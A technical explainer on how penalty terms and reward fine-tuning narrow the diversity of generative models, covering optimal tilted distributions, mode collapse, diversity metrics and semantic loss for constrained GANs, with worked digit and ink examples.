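# How constraint penalties reduce diversity in generative models

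## Penalties, generative models and the measurement of diversity

A generative model is a neural network that produces new examples resembling the ones it learned from, such as pictures of faces, paragraphs of text or simulated flows of air. Its builders often want the outputs to satisfy a constraint as well. An engineer wants designs that work, a physicist wants fields that obey an equation, and a company wants answers that are safe and not too long. A common way to impose such a constraint is to add a penalty to the training objective, a term that grows as the outputs violate the constraint. This often works well, but the penalty can also narrow the range of what the model produces, and a heavy enough penalty can leave it producing almost nothing.

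An image generator might be trained to draw handwritten digits in black ink on white paper, with a penalty for every dark pixel to keep the strokes thin. If an 8 needs about 120 dark pixels, a 1 about 40 and a blank page none, a small penalty makes the strokes a little thinner. As the penalty rises, 1s start to score better than 8s. Past some point the blank page scores better than any digit, because the penalty for drawing a digit outweighs the gain in likeness to real handwriting.

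Di Cerbo, Hirsa and Shayaan (2021) describe the reverse case in *Regularized Generative Adversarial Network*. They had pictures of 8 to 20 dark blobs and wanted a generator that draws one connected shape. Their score was the share of the dark area that belongs to the largest connected piece, so an all-black picture gets the maximum of 1. They write that if the score has too much weight, the best the model can do is produce entirely black images.

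Both cases fit one general objective:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[c(x)]$$

The network's adjustable parameters are θ, and $p_\theta$ is the distribution of outputs they produce. The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is small when the model does its main job, such as matching the data or earning a reward. The cost $c(x)$ is defined for a single output x, and the expectation averages it over everything the model produces. The penalty weight λ sets the trade-off between the two terms, so lowering the average cost by one unit offsets λ units of extra task loss. With λ = 0.01, removing an average of 80 dark pixels per image offsets 0.8 units of extra task loss.

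The penalty term is computed for each output separately. A thousand different images with equally low penalties have the same average penalty as a thousand copies of one of them, so only the task loss can preserve diversity. How well it does so depends on how the model learns.

### How the models learn

Lu (2026) points out in *Generative Models* that many different pictures of a horse are plausible and no single one is best. Researchers therefore treat the data as samples from an unknown probability distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, and train the network so that its own distribution is close to $p_{\text{data}}$. The network then generates new data by drawing samples from its distribution.

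A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator G turns random noise z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. They train against each other on

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

With a perfect discriminator, training a GAN's generator amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the derivation. The divergence is zero only when the distributions coincide, so in theory a digit generator that never draws an 8 has not reached the minimum. In practice, training uses small batches of data. Gong, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* that a batch can miss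 some kinds of data, and that a generator matching only the kinds in the batch is then already at the minimum for that step. GANs lose variety for reasons like this even without a side constraint, so it is harder to attribute the loss to a penalty when there is one.

Diffusion models start from the other end. Training mixes a clean example with random noise, in varying amounts, and the network learns to recover the clean example, usually by minimizing the squared error. To generate, one starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. When researchers add a physical penalty, they typically apply it to the network's guess at the clean example during training and not to a finished sample. Bien, Darouich and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models*, write the loss for one noise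 level as

$$\|x_0-\hat{x}_0\|^2 + \eta\,\|R(\hat{x}_0)\|^2$$

where $x_0$ is the clean example, $\hat{x}_0$ the guess, R the residual (the amount by which a field fails to satisfy its equation) and η the weight of the penalty relative to denoising.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before, and the first stage of training raises the probability of real text. This is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model:

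$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]$$

If the model gives zero probability to some kind of text that occurs in the data, the divergence is infinite. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* notes, this pushes the model to cover everything in the data.

Fine-tuning on a reward removes that protection. The model generates outputs, a scoring function rates them, and training raises the average score. The data no longer appear in the objective, and repeating one excellent answer earns as much reward as giving a thousand different answers with the same score. Developers fine-tune image generators in the same way. *Improving image generative models with human interactions* (2017) tuned a GAN on a very heavily weighted reward that estimated how people would interact with an image. The tuned images generally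 seemed to have fewer modes, or distinct kinds. The researchers note that, at the extreme, one could drop the original generator loss and train until the model produces a single optimal image. They kept that loss, partly because it held the images near real ones.

### What the side term charges for

The simplest side term is a yes-or-no rule. It sets $c(x)=1$ if the output breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of $c(x)$ is the share of outputs that violate the rule. All outputs that comply, together called the feasible set, score 0, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. Whether a blank image complies depends on the wording. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (2025) requires images of white digits on black to have at least 100 bright pixels. *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026) fixes the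 sum of all pixel intensities at exactly 100. A blank image fails both rules but would pass one that only forbids malformed strokes.

Yes-or-no rules are hard to train on because a small change to an output usually doesn't change the result. The connectedness score of Di Cerbo and colleagues is not strictly yes-or-no, but it has the same problem. For two separate discs of equal size, the score stays at 0.5 however close they are, then jumps to 1 when they touch. The team had to train a second network to approximate the score smoothly. Many rules become graded when they are written into training code.

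A graded penalty, such as one on the number of dark pixels or words, counts every unit, including units that nobody objected to, and the pressure stops only at the minimum. For dark pixels, only the blank image reaches that minimum. The squared residual of a physical equation is also graded, but every field that solves the equation reaches its minimum of zero. Bien and colleagues stress that this set of solutions is normally larger than the set of fields that occur in the data, since the data come from a limited range of starting conditions and physical parameters. A residual of zero therefore doesn't establish that a field is of the wanted kind. For example, a field of zeros solves several common equations exactly.

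Other penalties discourage the model from departing from a reference distribution, usually that of the model before fine-tuning. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the usual method as raising the reward while staying close to the original model, most often through a KL penalty. This penalty applies to the whole distribution rather than to single outputs, and it is zero when the model has not changed. It therefore pulls the model towards the variety of the original and against the reward.

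However, the usual KL penalty runs in the opposite direction from the KL divergence used in pretraining, because it averages over the fine-tuned model's own outputs. Suppose the reference model draws ten digits equally often, and the tuned model draws only 1s, with the same distribution of 1s as the reference model. The KL penalty is then log 10, or about 2.3, whereas the divergence in the pretraining direction would be infinite. Because the penalty for dropping nine of the ten digits is finite, a large enough reward can outweigh it.

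Not every penalty reduces diversity. Gong and colleagues, for example, penalize a GAN for differences between the means and standard deviations of its images and those of the real data. This penalty is zero when the generator matches the data, so adding it does not change the best solution, whatever the penalty's weight. A penalty and the task conflict only when their minima are in different places.

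### Four outcomes that share a name

"Collapse" covers several things that can go wrong, and the digit generator can show them all.

A model trained on handwritten digits may stop drawing 8s and 0s while still drawing varied 1s and 7s, which is called mode dropping or inter-mode collapse. Or it may keep drawing all ten digits but make all its 3s look alike. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) calls this intra-mode collapse and shows that it can persist after a stabilizing technique has fixed the mode dropping. Reward-tuned image models often develop the same problem, and *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows them converging on similar faces and camera angles. But a penalty or reward is not the only possible cause. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), a diffusion model lost variance within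 its modes because its architecture did not suit the data.

The generator may instead keep all its digits and handwriting styles and only make the strokes faint. This removes the penalized feature but keeps most of the variety, which may be what the builders asked for. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) saw a similar result in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, where rewarding a face generator for images that compress into small files made the faces darker but left them varied.

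The last case is blank output, a trivial solution that satisfies the penalty without performing the task. Blank output can also occur when the penalty is weak, so it does not prove that the penalty is excessive. *Pixel-wise Conditioning of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) trained GANs with a penalty for failing to match a few known pixel values, and got completely black images when the penalty weight λ was small. The paper describes this as a failure to learn.

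The terminology is not settled. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, test for "mode collapse" with a model that covers two clusters of real data with a single wide cluster, which is nearly the opposite of concentration. The similar term "model collapse" usually refers to the decay of models trained on the output of earlier models.

### What the measures register

The crudest measure of diversity is the share of unique samples in a set of, say, a thousand outputs. It detects exact repetition, which makes it useful for text or molecules, but it misses near-copies. A thousand blank pages that each had one grey dot in a different place would all count as unique.

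Average pairwise distance is the mean distance between all pairs of outputs. It depends on the choice of distance, and it can be higher for a model that has lost most of the variety in the data than for the data themselves. If the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance between two of them is 1/3. A model that produces only the values 0 and 1, each half the time, scores 1/2, even though it misses every value in between.

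For physical fields, Bien and colleagues report the ratio of generated to real standard deviation, where 1 is ideal. They compute the standard deviation within each field and then average over fields. A ratio far below 1 means the generated fields are much flatter than the real ones. But a model that outputs the same realistic field every time would score close to 1, because the calculation never compares one field with another.

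They also use maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares two sets of samples through a similarity function k:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are generated samples and y and y′ are real ones. MMD rises when generated samples resemble each other more than they resemble real ones. With a suitable k, it is zero only when the distributions are equal. But Bien and colleagues apply it to summary features such as amplitude and steepest gradient, so samples can lose variety that those features don't record without changing the score. It is also impossible to tell from a high MMD alone which of the four outcomes has occurred.

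Two scores for generated images use Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The Inception Score is high when the network classifies each image confidently and the classes vary across images. It doesn't use real data, and a model that repeated one perfect picture per class would get the top score. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of the network's internal features for real and generated images, and lower is better. It combines realism and variety into one number. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) found in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* that FID is sensitive to mode dropping but can't distinguish one kind of failure from another.

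The choice of network matters too. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) warns that FID can mislead on faces, which are unlike most of ImageNet. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 people to distinguish real images from the output of 41 models, and found that no existing metric correlated strongly with their judgments.

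As a remedy, Sajjadi and colleagues proposed reporting two numbers, precision and recall. Roughly, precision is the share of generated samples that look like real data, and recall is the share of real data that the model could have produced. But recall can be high even when a region gets very few samples. *CADMA* (2026) moved samples step by step from six clusters into a seventh, and several recall measures stayed high even after most of the samples had moved. Coverage, a measure from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), is often stricter. When Lin and colleagues stabilized a GAN on ring-shaped data, recall rose from 0.754 to 0.948, while coverage rose only from 0.336 to 0.372. However, Räisä and colleagues tested the popular measures of realism and diversity, including coverage, with a set of simple checks, and every measure failed many of them.

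A higher diversity score is not always an improvement. When Barceló and colleagues rewarded compressible faces, the Inception Score rose from 2.07 to 2.28, and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct samples, rose from 10.34 to 13.04. They caution that a higher Vendi score does not guarantee variety within the original distribution, and they aim for a score close to the original model's.

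A loss of variety matters largely because it may not show up in the numbers that builders usually watch. Suppose that the digit generator draws all ten digits equally often under a yes-or-no limit on ink. Of its 1s and 7s, 98% are legible and all stay within the limit. Of the other eight digits, 88% are legible and 75% stay within the limit. Now suppose that a penalty leads the generator to draw only 1s and 7s, exactly as well as before.

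| | All ten digits | Only 1s and 7s |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | 90% | 98% |
| Within the ink limit | 80% | 100% |
| Kinds of digit drawn | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Average quality and compliance have both improved, but only because the model leaves out the harder digits. The individual drawings are no better. The share of unique samples might not change at all, since the 1s can all differ from one another.

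Real models show the same pattern. On a toy dataset of several clusters, Lin and colleagues' plain GAN had the best precision of four variants (0.992) and the worst coverage (0.083). When Barceló and colleagues rewarded attractive faces, the mean aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.55 and the Vendi score fell from 10.34 to 4.55. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) relays a case from a study of deployed language-model systems in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

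## What the best distribution looks like as the penalty weight grows

A digit generator may stop drawing 8s because training went wrong or because a generator without 8s scores best on the objective. One way to separate these cases is to imagine a model that can produce any probability distribution over its possible outputs and that training brings to the exact optimum. If that model lacks variety, the objective is the cause.

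*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that common settings for fine-tuning on rewards define a best distribution with little diversity, so even flawless training would lead to mode collapse. The same kind of analysis works for a penalty. The result depends on what limits the penalty's influence, usually either a KL term towards a reference model or the likelihood of real data.

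### A penalty against a reference model

Let $p_0$ be the distribution of the reference model, $r(x)$ the reward for an output and $c(x)$ its cost. Fine-tuning looks for the distribution p that maximizes

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[r(x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p[c(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\|p_0)$$

where β is the weight of the KL term. The solution is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)-\lambda c(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

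where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take any other distribution p and write out the logarithm of its ratio to $p^*$:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} - \frac{r(x)-\lambda c(x)}{\beta} + \log Z$$

Now average both sides over outputs drawn from p. The left side becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(p\|p^*)$, and the first term on the right becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(p\|p_0)$. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

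$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\|p^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $J$ has a single maximum, at $p = p^*$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof for a finite set of outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative for each output to zero.

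The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call $p^*$ the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces how control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s and how researchers who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered it. Another common name is the tilted distribution, because it reweights the reference distribution.

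The reweighting is easiest to see by comparing two outputs x and y, since Z cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{[r(x)-\lambda c(x)]-[r(y)-\lambda c(y)]}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose again that the 8 has 120 dark pixels and the 1 has 40, and that there is no reward. If λ/β is 0.01 per pixel, the penalty lowers the probability of the 8 relative to the 1 by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. Raising λ/β tenfold, to 0.1, increases the factor to $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, and the 8 almost disappears. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that rewards behave the same way. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and with a KL weight as low as 0.001 there is effectively only one solution left.

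Without a reward, the best distribution depends on the penalty weight λ and the KL weight β only through their ratio, λ/β. Halving β has the same effect as doubling λ, so a penalty that was harmless in one training run can narrow the output in another with a smaller KL weight.

The formula also shows that an output the reference model never produces stays at zero probability, whatever its reward, while every other output keeps some probability at any finite weight. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove this and present it as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is true but weak. With λ/β equal to 1, an 8 is about $5\times10^{34}$ times less likely than a 1, so in practice nobody would ever see an 8.

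### How quickly the distribution moves

To isolate the effect of the penalty, set the reward to zero and β to 1. Write $p_\lambda$ for the tilted distribution at weight λ, and $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ and $\text{Var}_\lambda$ for the mean and variance under it. Differentiating the formula for $p^*$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,p_\lambda(x) = p_\lambda(x)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c]-c(x)\big)$$

Outputs that cost more than the current average lose probability, and cheaper ones gain it. Since the average itself falls as λ grows, an output can gain at low weights and lose at higher ones. Multiplying each side by $c(x)$ and adding up over all outputs gives the speed at which the expected cost falls:

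$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[c]^2-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c^2] = -\text{Var}_\lambda(c)$$

So the penalty works quickly while the outputs differ widely in cost, and it stops working when they all cost the same.

The distance from the reference model follows in a similar way. Dymetman's identities give $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\lambda\|p_0) = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c]-\log Z$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is $-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c]$. Differentiating the whole expression leaves

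$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\lambda\|p_0) = \lambda\,\text{Var}_\lambda(c)$$

At weight λ, each further unit of cost reduction adds λ units of divergence, so reducing the cost adds almost no divergence when λ is small and much more as λ grows.

Dymetman shows that among all distributions with the same average cost, the tilted distribution is the closest to the reference in this KL divergence. If the result still has too little variety, the cause is probably the cost or the weight, not how the optimum spreads the change over the outputs.

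### Where a very heavy penalty leads

Under a yes-or-no rule, valid outputs cost 0 and invalid ones cost 1. Tilting therefore multiplies every invalid output by $e^{-\lambda}$ and leaves the valid ones alone, apart from the common factor 1/Z. If a share v of the reference model's outputs is valid, the valid share at weight λ is

$$\frac{v}{v+(1-v)e^{-\lambda}}$$

If a fraction v = 0.8 of the reference model's outputs are valid, the optimal distribution puts 98.8% of its probability on valid outputs at λ = 3. As λ grows without limit, the optimum approaches the reference distribution conditioned on validity, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the reference model and discarding invalid outputs. The valid outputs keep the same proportions relative to each other at every λ.

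Suppose the reference model is the earlier ten-digit generator, whose 1s and 7s all stay within the ink limit while only 75% of its other digits do. Even an infinitely heavy penalty only raises the optimal share of 1s and 7s from 10% to 12.5% each and lowers that of the other digits from 10% to about 9.4% each. If a real generator under this rule ended up drawing only 1s and 7s, the optimum would not explain it.

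However, unchanged proportions also preserve any imbalance in the reference model. Suppose it gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. After conditioning on correctness, the common answer has 97% of the probability and the rare one has 3%. GX-Chen and colleagues count this among the causes of collapse and point out that weakening the KL term does not help the rare answer. The imbalance comes from the reference model, though, and removing the wrong answers only makes it more visible.

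With a graded penalty, by contrast, only the outputs with the lowest penalty that the reference model can produce remain as the weight λ grows. Relative to these, the probability of an output whose penalty is d higher is multiplied by $e^{-\lambda d}$, which goes to zero for any positive d. If the penalty counts dark pixels, only the blank page remains. If it is a squared residual, all the exact solutions that the reference model can produce remain, though for continuous fields their proportions can shift, because solutions around which the residual rises steeply lose weight. A threshold constraint gives no further credit for going below a stated level, so it treats all outputs below that level alike, as a yes-or-no rule would.

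The KL term cannot prevent this, because the KL divergence is again finite. If the lowest-penalty outputs make up a share s of the reference distribution, the divergence never exceeds log(1/s). If those outputs are blank pages and make up one in a thousand reference outputs, this limit is about 6.9.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates a classical way to draw exact samples from the tilted distribution without training anything. One samples from the reference model and accepts each output with a probability that depends on its reward. With a cost in place of the reward and β = 1, the acceptance probability is $e^{-\lambda(c(x)-c_{\min})}$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest possible cost. Under a heavy graded penalty, the procedure rejects almost every output, and nearly all the outputs it accepts are trivial.

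### A penalty added to the likelihood of data

A model that learns from data while paying a penalty has a different optimum. It minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\|p)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]$, which is the same as maximizing

$$\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log p(x) - \lambda\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so let ν be the multiplier for that condition. For an output that occurs in the data, setting the derivative to zero gives

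$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p(x)}-\lambda c(x)-\nu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\nu+\lambda c(x)}$$

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives this form alongside the exponential one, for rewards instead of costs. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) had already used this form to explain how the game-playing program AlphaZero divides its search among possible moves.

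With likelihood training, the cost is now in a denominator instead of an exponent, so the penalty is much gentler on kinds of output that occur in the data, which helps preserve their variety. If ν is zero or positive and one output has four times the cost of another, the penalty can reduce its probability relative to the other's by at most a factor of four, however large λ becomes.

That protection doesn't extend to keeping other things out. Consider a blank page that costs nothing and never occurs in the data. It contributes nothing to the likelihood and nothing to the penalty, so only ν determines whether the optimum includes it. While ν is positive, probability is better spent on real data and the blank page gets none. A heavier penalty pushes ν down. If ν reaches zero, the outputs from the data have a total probability of

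$$\sum_x\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\lambda c(x)}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[\frac{1}{c}\right]$$

Once λ exceeds the data average of 1/c, this total is less than one, and the blank page takes the rest:

$$p(\text{blank}) = 1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[\frac{1}{c}\right]$$

For digits that need between 40 and 120 dark pixels, the changeover lies somewhere between λ = 1/120 and λ = 1/40 per pixel.

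The likelihood measures only how much probability the real examples receive, so a model can produce many blanks and still cover the data. If 90% of the output is blank and the rest is in the right proportions, every real example has a tenth of its former probability, and the loss rises by log 10, or about 2.3. Dropping a kind altogether would make the loss infinite, so the way to reduce ink with the least increase in loss is to keep every kind and make them all rarer.

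GX-Chen and colleagues give a related warning about reward training with a KL term in this direction. Adding a reward changes the target distribution, and the new target need not cover all the modes, even though people expect this direction to cover them.

### Three kinds of picture and a blank page

To compare the two optima, suppose a dataset holds three kinds of picture, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which need c = 1, 2 and 4 units of ink. A blank page needs none. The average of 1/c is 0.5/1 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/4 = 0.7, so the best distribution under likelihood plus penalty includes blank pages once λ exceeds 0.7.

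Under tilting, a penalty can make blanks more common only if the reference model sometimes produces them. Suppose one in a thousand of its outputs is blank, and the rest are split among the three kinds of picture in the same proportions as in the data. There is no reward, and β is 1. The percentages come from the two formulas, not from an experiment.

| Objective | λ | Blank | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units |
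|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood plus penalty | 0 | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| | 0.7 | 0% | 71.4% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| | 3 | 76.7% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| | 7 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| | 10 | 93.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Tilted reference | 0 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| | 0.7 | 0.3% | 74.0% | 22.1% | 3.6% |
| | 3 | 3.8% | 93.4% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| | 7 | 68.7% | 31.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
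| | 10 | 97.8% | 2.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At λ = 3, likelihood plus penalty yields mostly blank pages, but the other outputs still include all three kinds of picture, in proportions of roughly 71, 21 and 7%. Those proportions are the same at every weight above 0.7. The tilted model still produces few blanks at λ = 3, but nearly all its other outputs are the lightest kind of picture.

Under likelihood plus penalty, blank pictures would still appear early as λ grows even if the training data contained some. If one in a thousand training pictures were blank, the shift to blanks would only become gradual. About 3% of the model's pictures would be blank at λ = 0.7, and still 90% at λ = 7.

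Under tilting, it takes a higher penalty weight for blanks to take over because they are rare in the reference distribution, but their rarity raises that weight only modestly. Blanks overtake the lightest pictures when $e^{\lambda}$ exceeds the ratio of their reference probabilities, which is about 500, so this happens at λ = 6.2. If blanks were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million pictures from the reference model, it would happen at λ = 13.1, only about double the weight.

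A builder who tried tilting with penalty weights only up to 3 would be wrong to conclude that the model had become insensitive to the penalty. The average amount of ink falls from 1.90 units at λ = 0 to 1.22 at λ = 1, and then seems to settle, with 1.06 at λ = 2 and 0.99 at λ = 3. By then almost every picture uses one unit, so the variance in ink is small and a heavier penalty changes little. The variance rises again as blank pictures become more common, and the average falls to 0.31 at λ = 7 and 0.02 at λ = 10.

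A diversity score can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by the chance that two independent samples coincide. The reciprocal of that chance is an effective number of kinds. This number is 2.63 for the data, which has three kinds of picture. It is 2.74 for likelihood plus penalty at λ = 1, because 30% of the output is now blank and blanks count as a fourth kind. Under tilting, it falls to about 1.1 at λ = 3 and then rises to about 1.8 at λ = 7, again only because of the blanks.

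GANs have an optimum of their own. With a perfect discriminator the generator minimizes twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus the penalty, and a calculation like the one for likelihood gives

$$p(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{e^{\lambda c(x)}-1}$$

for the real kinds of picture once blanks have appeared. In the example they appear at λ of about 0.49, earlier than under likelihood, and they make up 97% of the output at λ = 3. The darkest pictures also dwindle exponentially, as they do under tilting. An ideal GAN thus has the weaknesses of both other objectives, because its divergence puts only a finite price on dropping real pictures and on adding blank ones.

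### Variety that training loses by itself

Real networks can't represent every distribution, and they never reach the exact optimum. Both shortcomings can remove diversity that the optimum would keep.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains that maximizing the rearranged objective $J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\|p^*)$ amounts to minimizing the divergence from the model $p$ to the tilted distribution $p^*$. Suppose that $p^*$ has two equally likely clusters far apart, but the network can only produce a single cluster. If the network matches one cluster perfectly and omits the other, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If it stretches over both, many of its outputs land in the empty region between them, and the divergence can be much larger. The network then does best by dropping one cluster, even though the optimum for an unrestricted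 network includes both.

How much this matters for large models is less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends less on the direction of the KL divergence than people assume, and mainly on the strength of the KL term and on how rewards compare with the reference probabilities. That is plausible for a network flexible enough to represent many clusters, because its coverage is then limited mainly by the shape of the optimal distribution.

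Noise in the gradients can reduce variety even when the objective rewards all correct answers equally. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a small transformer that had to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Every correct path earned a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. Under policy gradient (a basic reinforcement learning method) with no KL term, the diversity of the paths fell throughout training, even after the model had reached 100% accuracy on the training problems and there was no more reward to gain.

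They prove that with these rewards, each step has the same loss as ordinary training on the correct paths that the model has just generated, which suggests how diversity declines. Suppose that two correct paths are equally likely and the model trains on ten of its own samples. The samples split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, training makes the path with more samples more likely in the next batch, and nothing in the objective restores the balance. A KL term does counteract this drift, and Wang and colleagues found that it preserved diversity but sometimes reduced accuracy.

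*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse onto a few of many comparably good outcomes to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and argues that a KL term "merely opposes this pressure". The two accounts are compatible. Without a KL term, the optimum is the single best outcome if rewards differ even slightly. If the rewards are exactly equal, every mixture of the best outcomes is optimal, and the mixture the model learns depends on the training dynamics.

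Finite data also adds errors, but these don't always reduce diversity. Skobelev and colleagues distinguish the gap caused by the objective from the gap caused by finite samples, and they studied the second in ordinary fine-tuning on human examples. Before fine-tuning, three of their four language models repeated answers more often than the people in large social surveys, with coincidence rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. On programming problems, the models' initial rates ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level. With enough examples, the typical rates moved close to the human level in the surveys, and towards it from above and below on the programming problems. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference in coincidence probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, so a good enough fit guarantees roughly the right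 diversity.

This gives builders a way to tell the two kinds of collapse apart. If training caused the collapse, more data, a larger network or a better optimizer should restore variety. If the objective caused it, these improvements bring the model closer to a narrow optimum and can make the collapse worse. When there is a reference model and the penalty is moderate, the rejection procedure that Anil and colleagues describe offers a more direct check. If the accepted samples are varied and the fine-tuned model's are not, training caused the collapse. In the ink example, the procedure accepts about 2.7% of the reference model's samples at λ = 3 but only about one in 690 at λ = 7, so the check soon requires a lot of sampling as the penalty grows.

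Adversarial training is the hardest case to analyse in this way, because the discriminator changes along with the generator, so the generator's objective keeps changing. Juneja and colleagues trained two language models against each other, one to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and the other to detect them. Because ordinary gradient methods can cycle or diverge in such games, they added KL and entropy terms to both models' objectives to stabilise training. With those terms, they could prove that an equilibrium exists in which every output keeps some probability. They caution that the proof applies to distributions, so a single set of network weights may not achieve that equilibrium, and gradient-based training may not find it.

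## Rules that can be satisfied by leaving the object out

Many validity rules are conditional. A rule for video game levels might state that if a level has the top of a pipe, the rest of the pipe must be underneath. A level with no pipes also satisfies this rule, because the "if" part never applies. Logicians call this vacuous truth. A generator can therefore avoid a penalty either by drawing the object correctly or by leaving it out.

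Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks*. A Constrained Adversarial Network, or CAN, is a GAN with one extra term in the generator's objective:

$$\min_G\max_D\; f_{\text{GAN}}(G,D)+\lambda\,\big[-\log P_G(\text{valid})\big]$$

Here $f_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual GAN objective and $P_G(\text{valid})$ is the total probability that the generator produces a valid structure. The term in brackets is the semantic loss, which the team adopted from earlier work on teaching logical rules to neural networks.

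### How the semantic loss works

The derivation starts from a second discriminator that rejects every invalid structure. Used directly, this discriminator would make the generator's loss infinite if any invalid structure had nonzero probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Di Liello and colleagues therefore average over structures before taking the logarithm. This gives a lower bound on the original loss that is infinite only if every structure is invalid.

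When nearly all structures are valid, the semantic loss is almost the same as a yes-or-no penalty. If 10% of structures are invalid, the semantic loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, and the yes-or-no penalty is 0.1. If 90% are invalid, the semantic loss is about 2.3 and the yes-or-no penalty is 0.9, so the semantic loss penalizes invalid structures more heavily when valid ones are rare.

Semantic loss is smooth, which makes it easier to train on than a rule applied to finished samples. The generator outputs a probability for each possible tile or atom, and the loss adds up the probabilities of all valid combinations. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) explains how software can turn a rule into a circuit of sums and products that does this addition quickly. The generator needs the circuit only during training.

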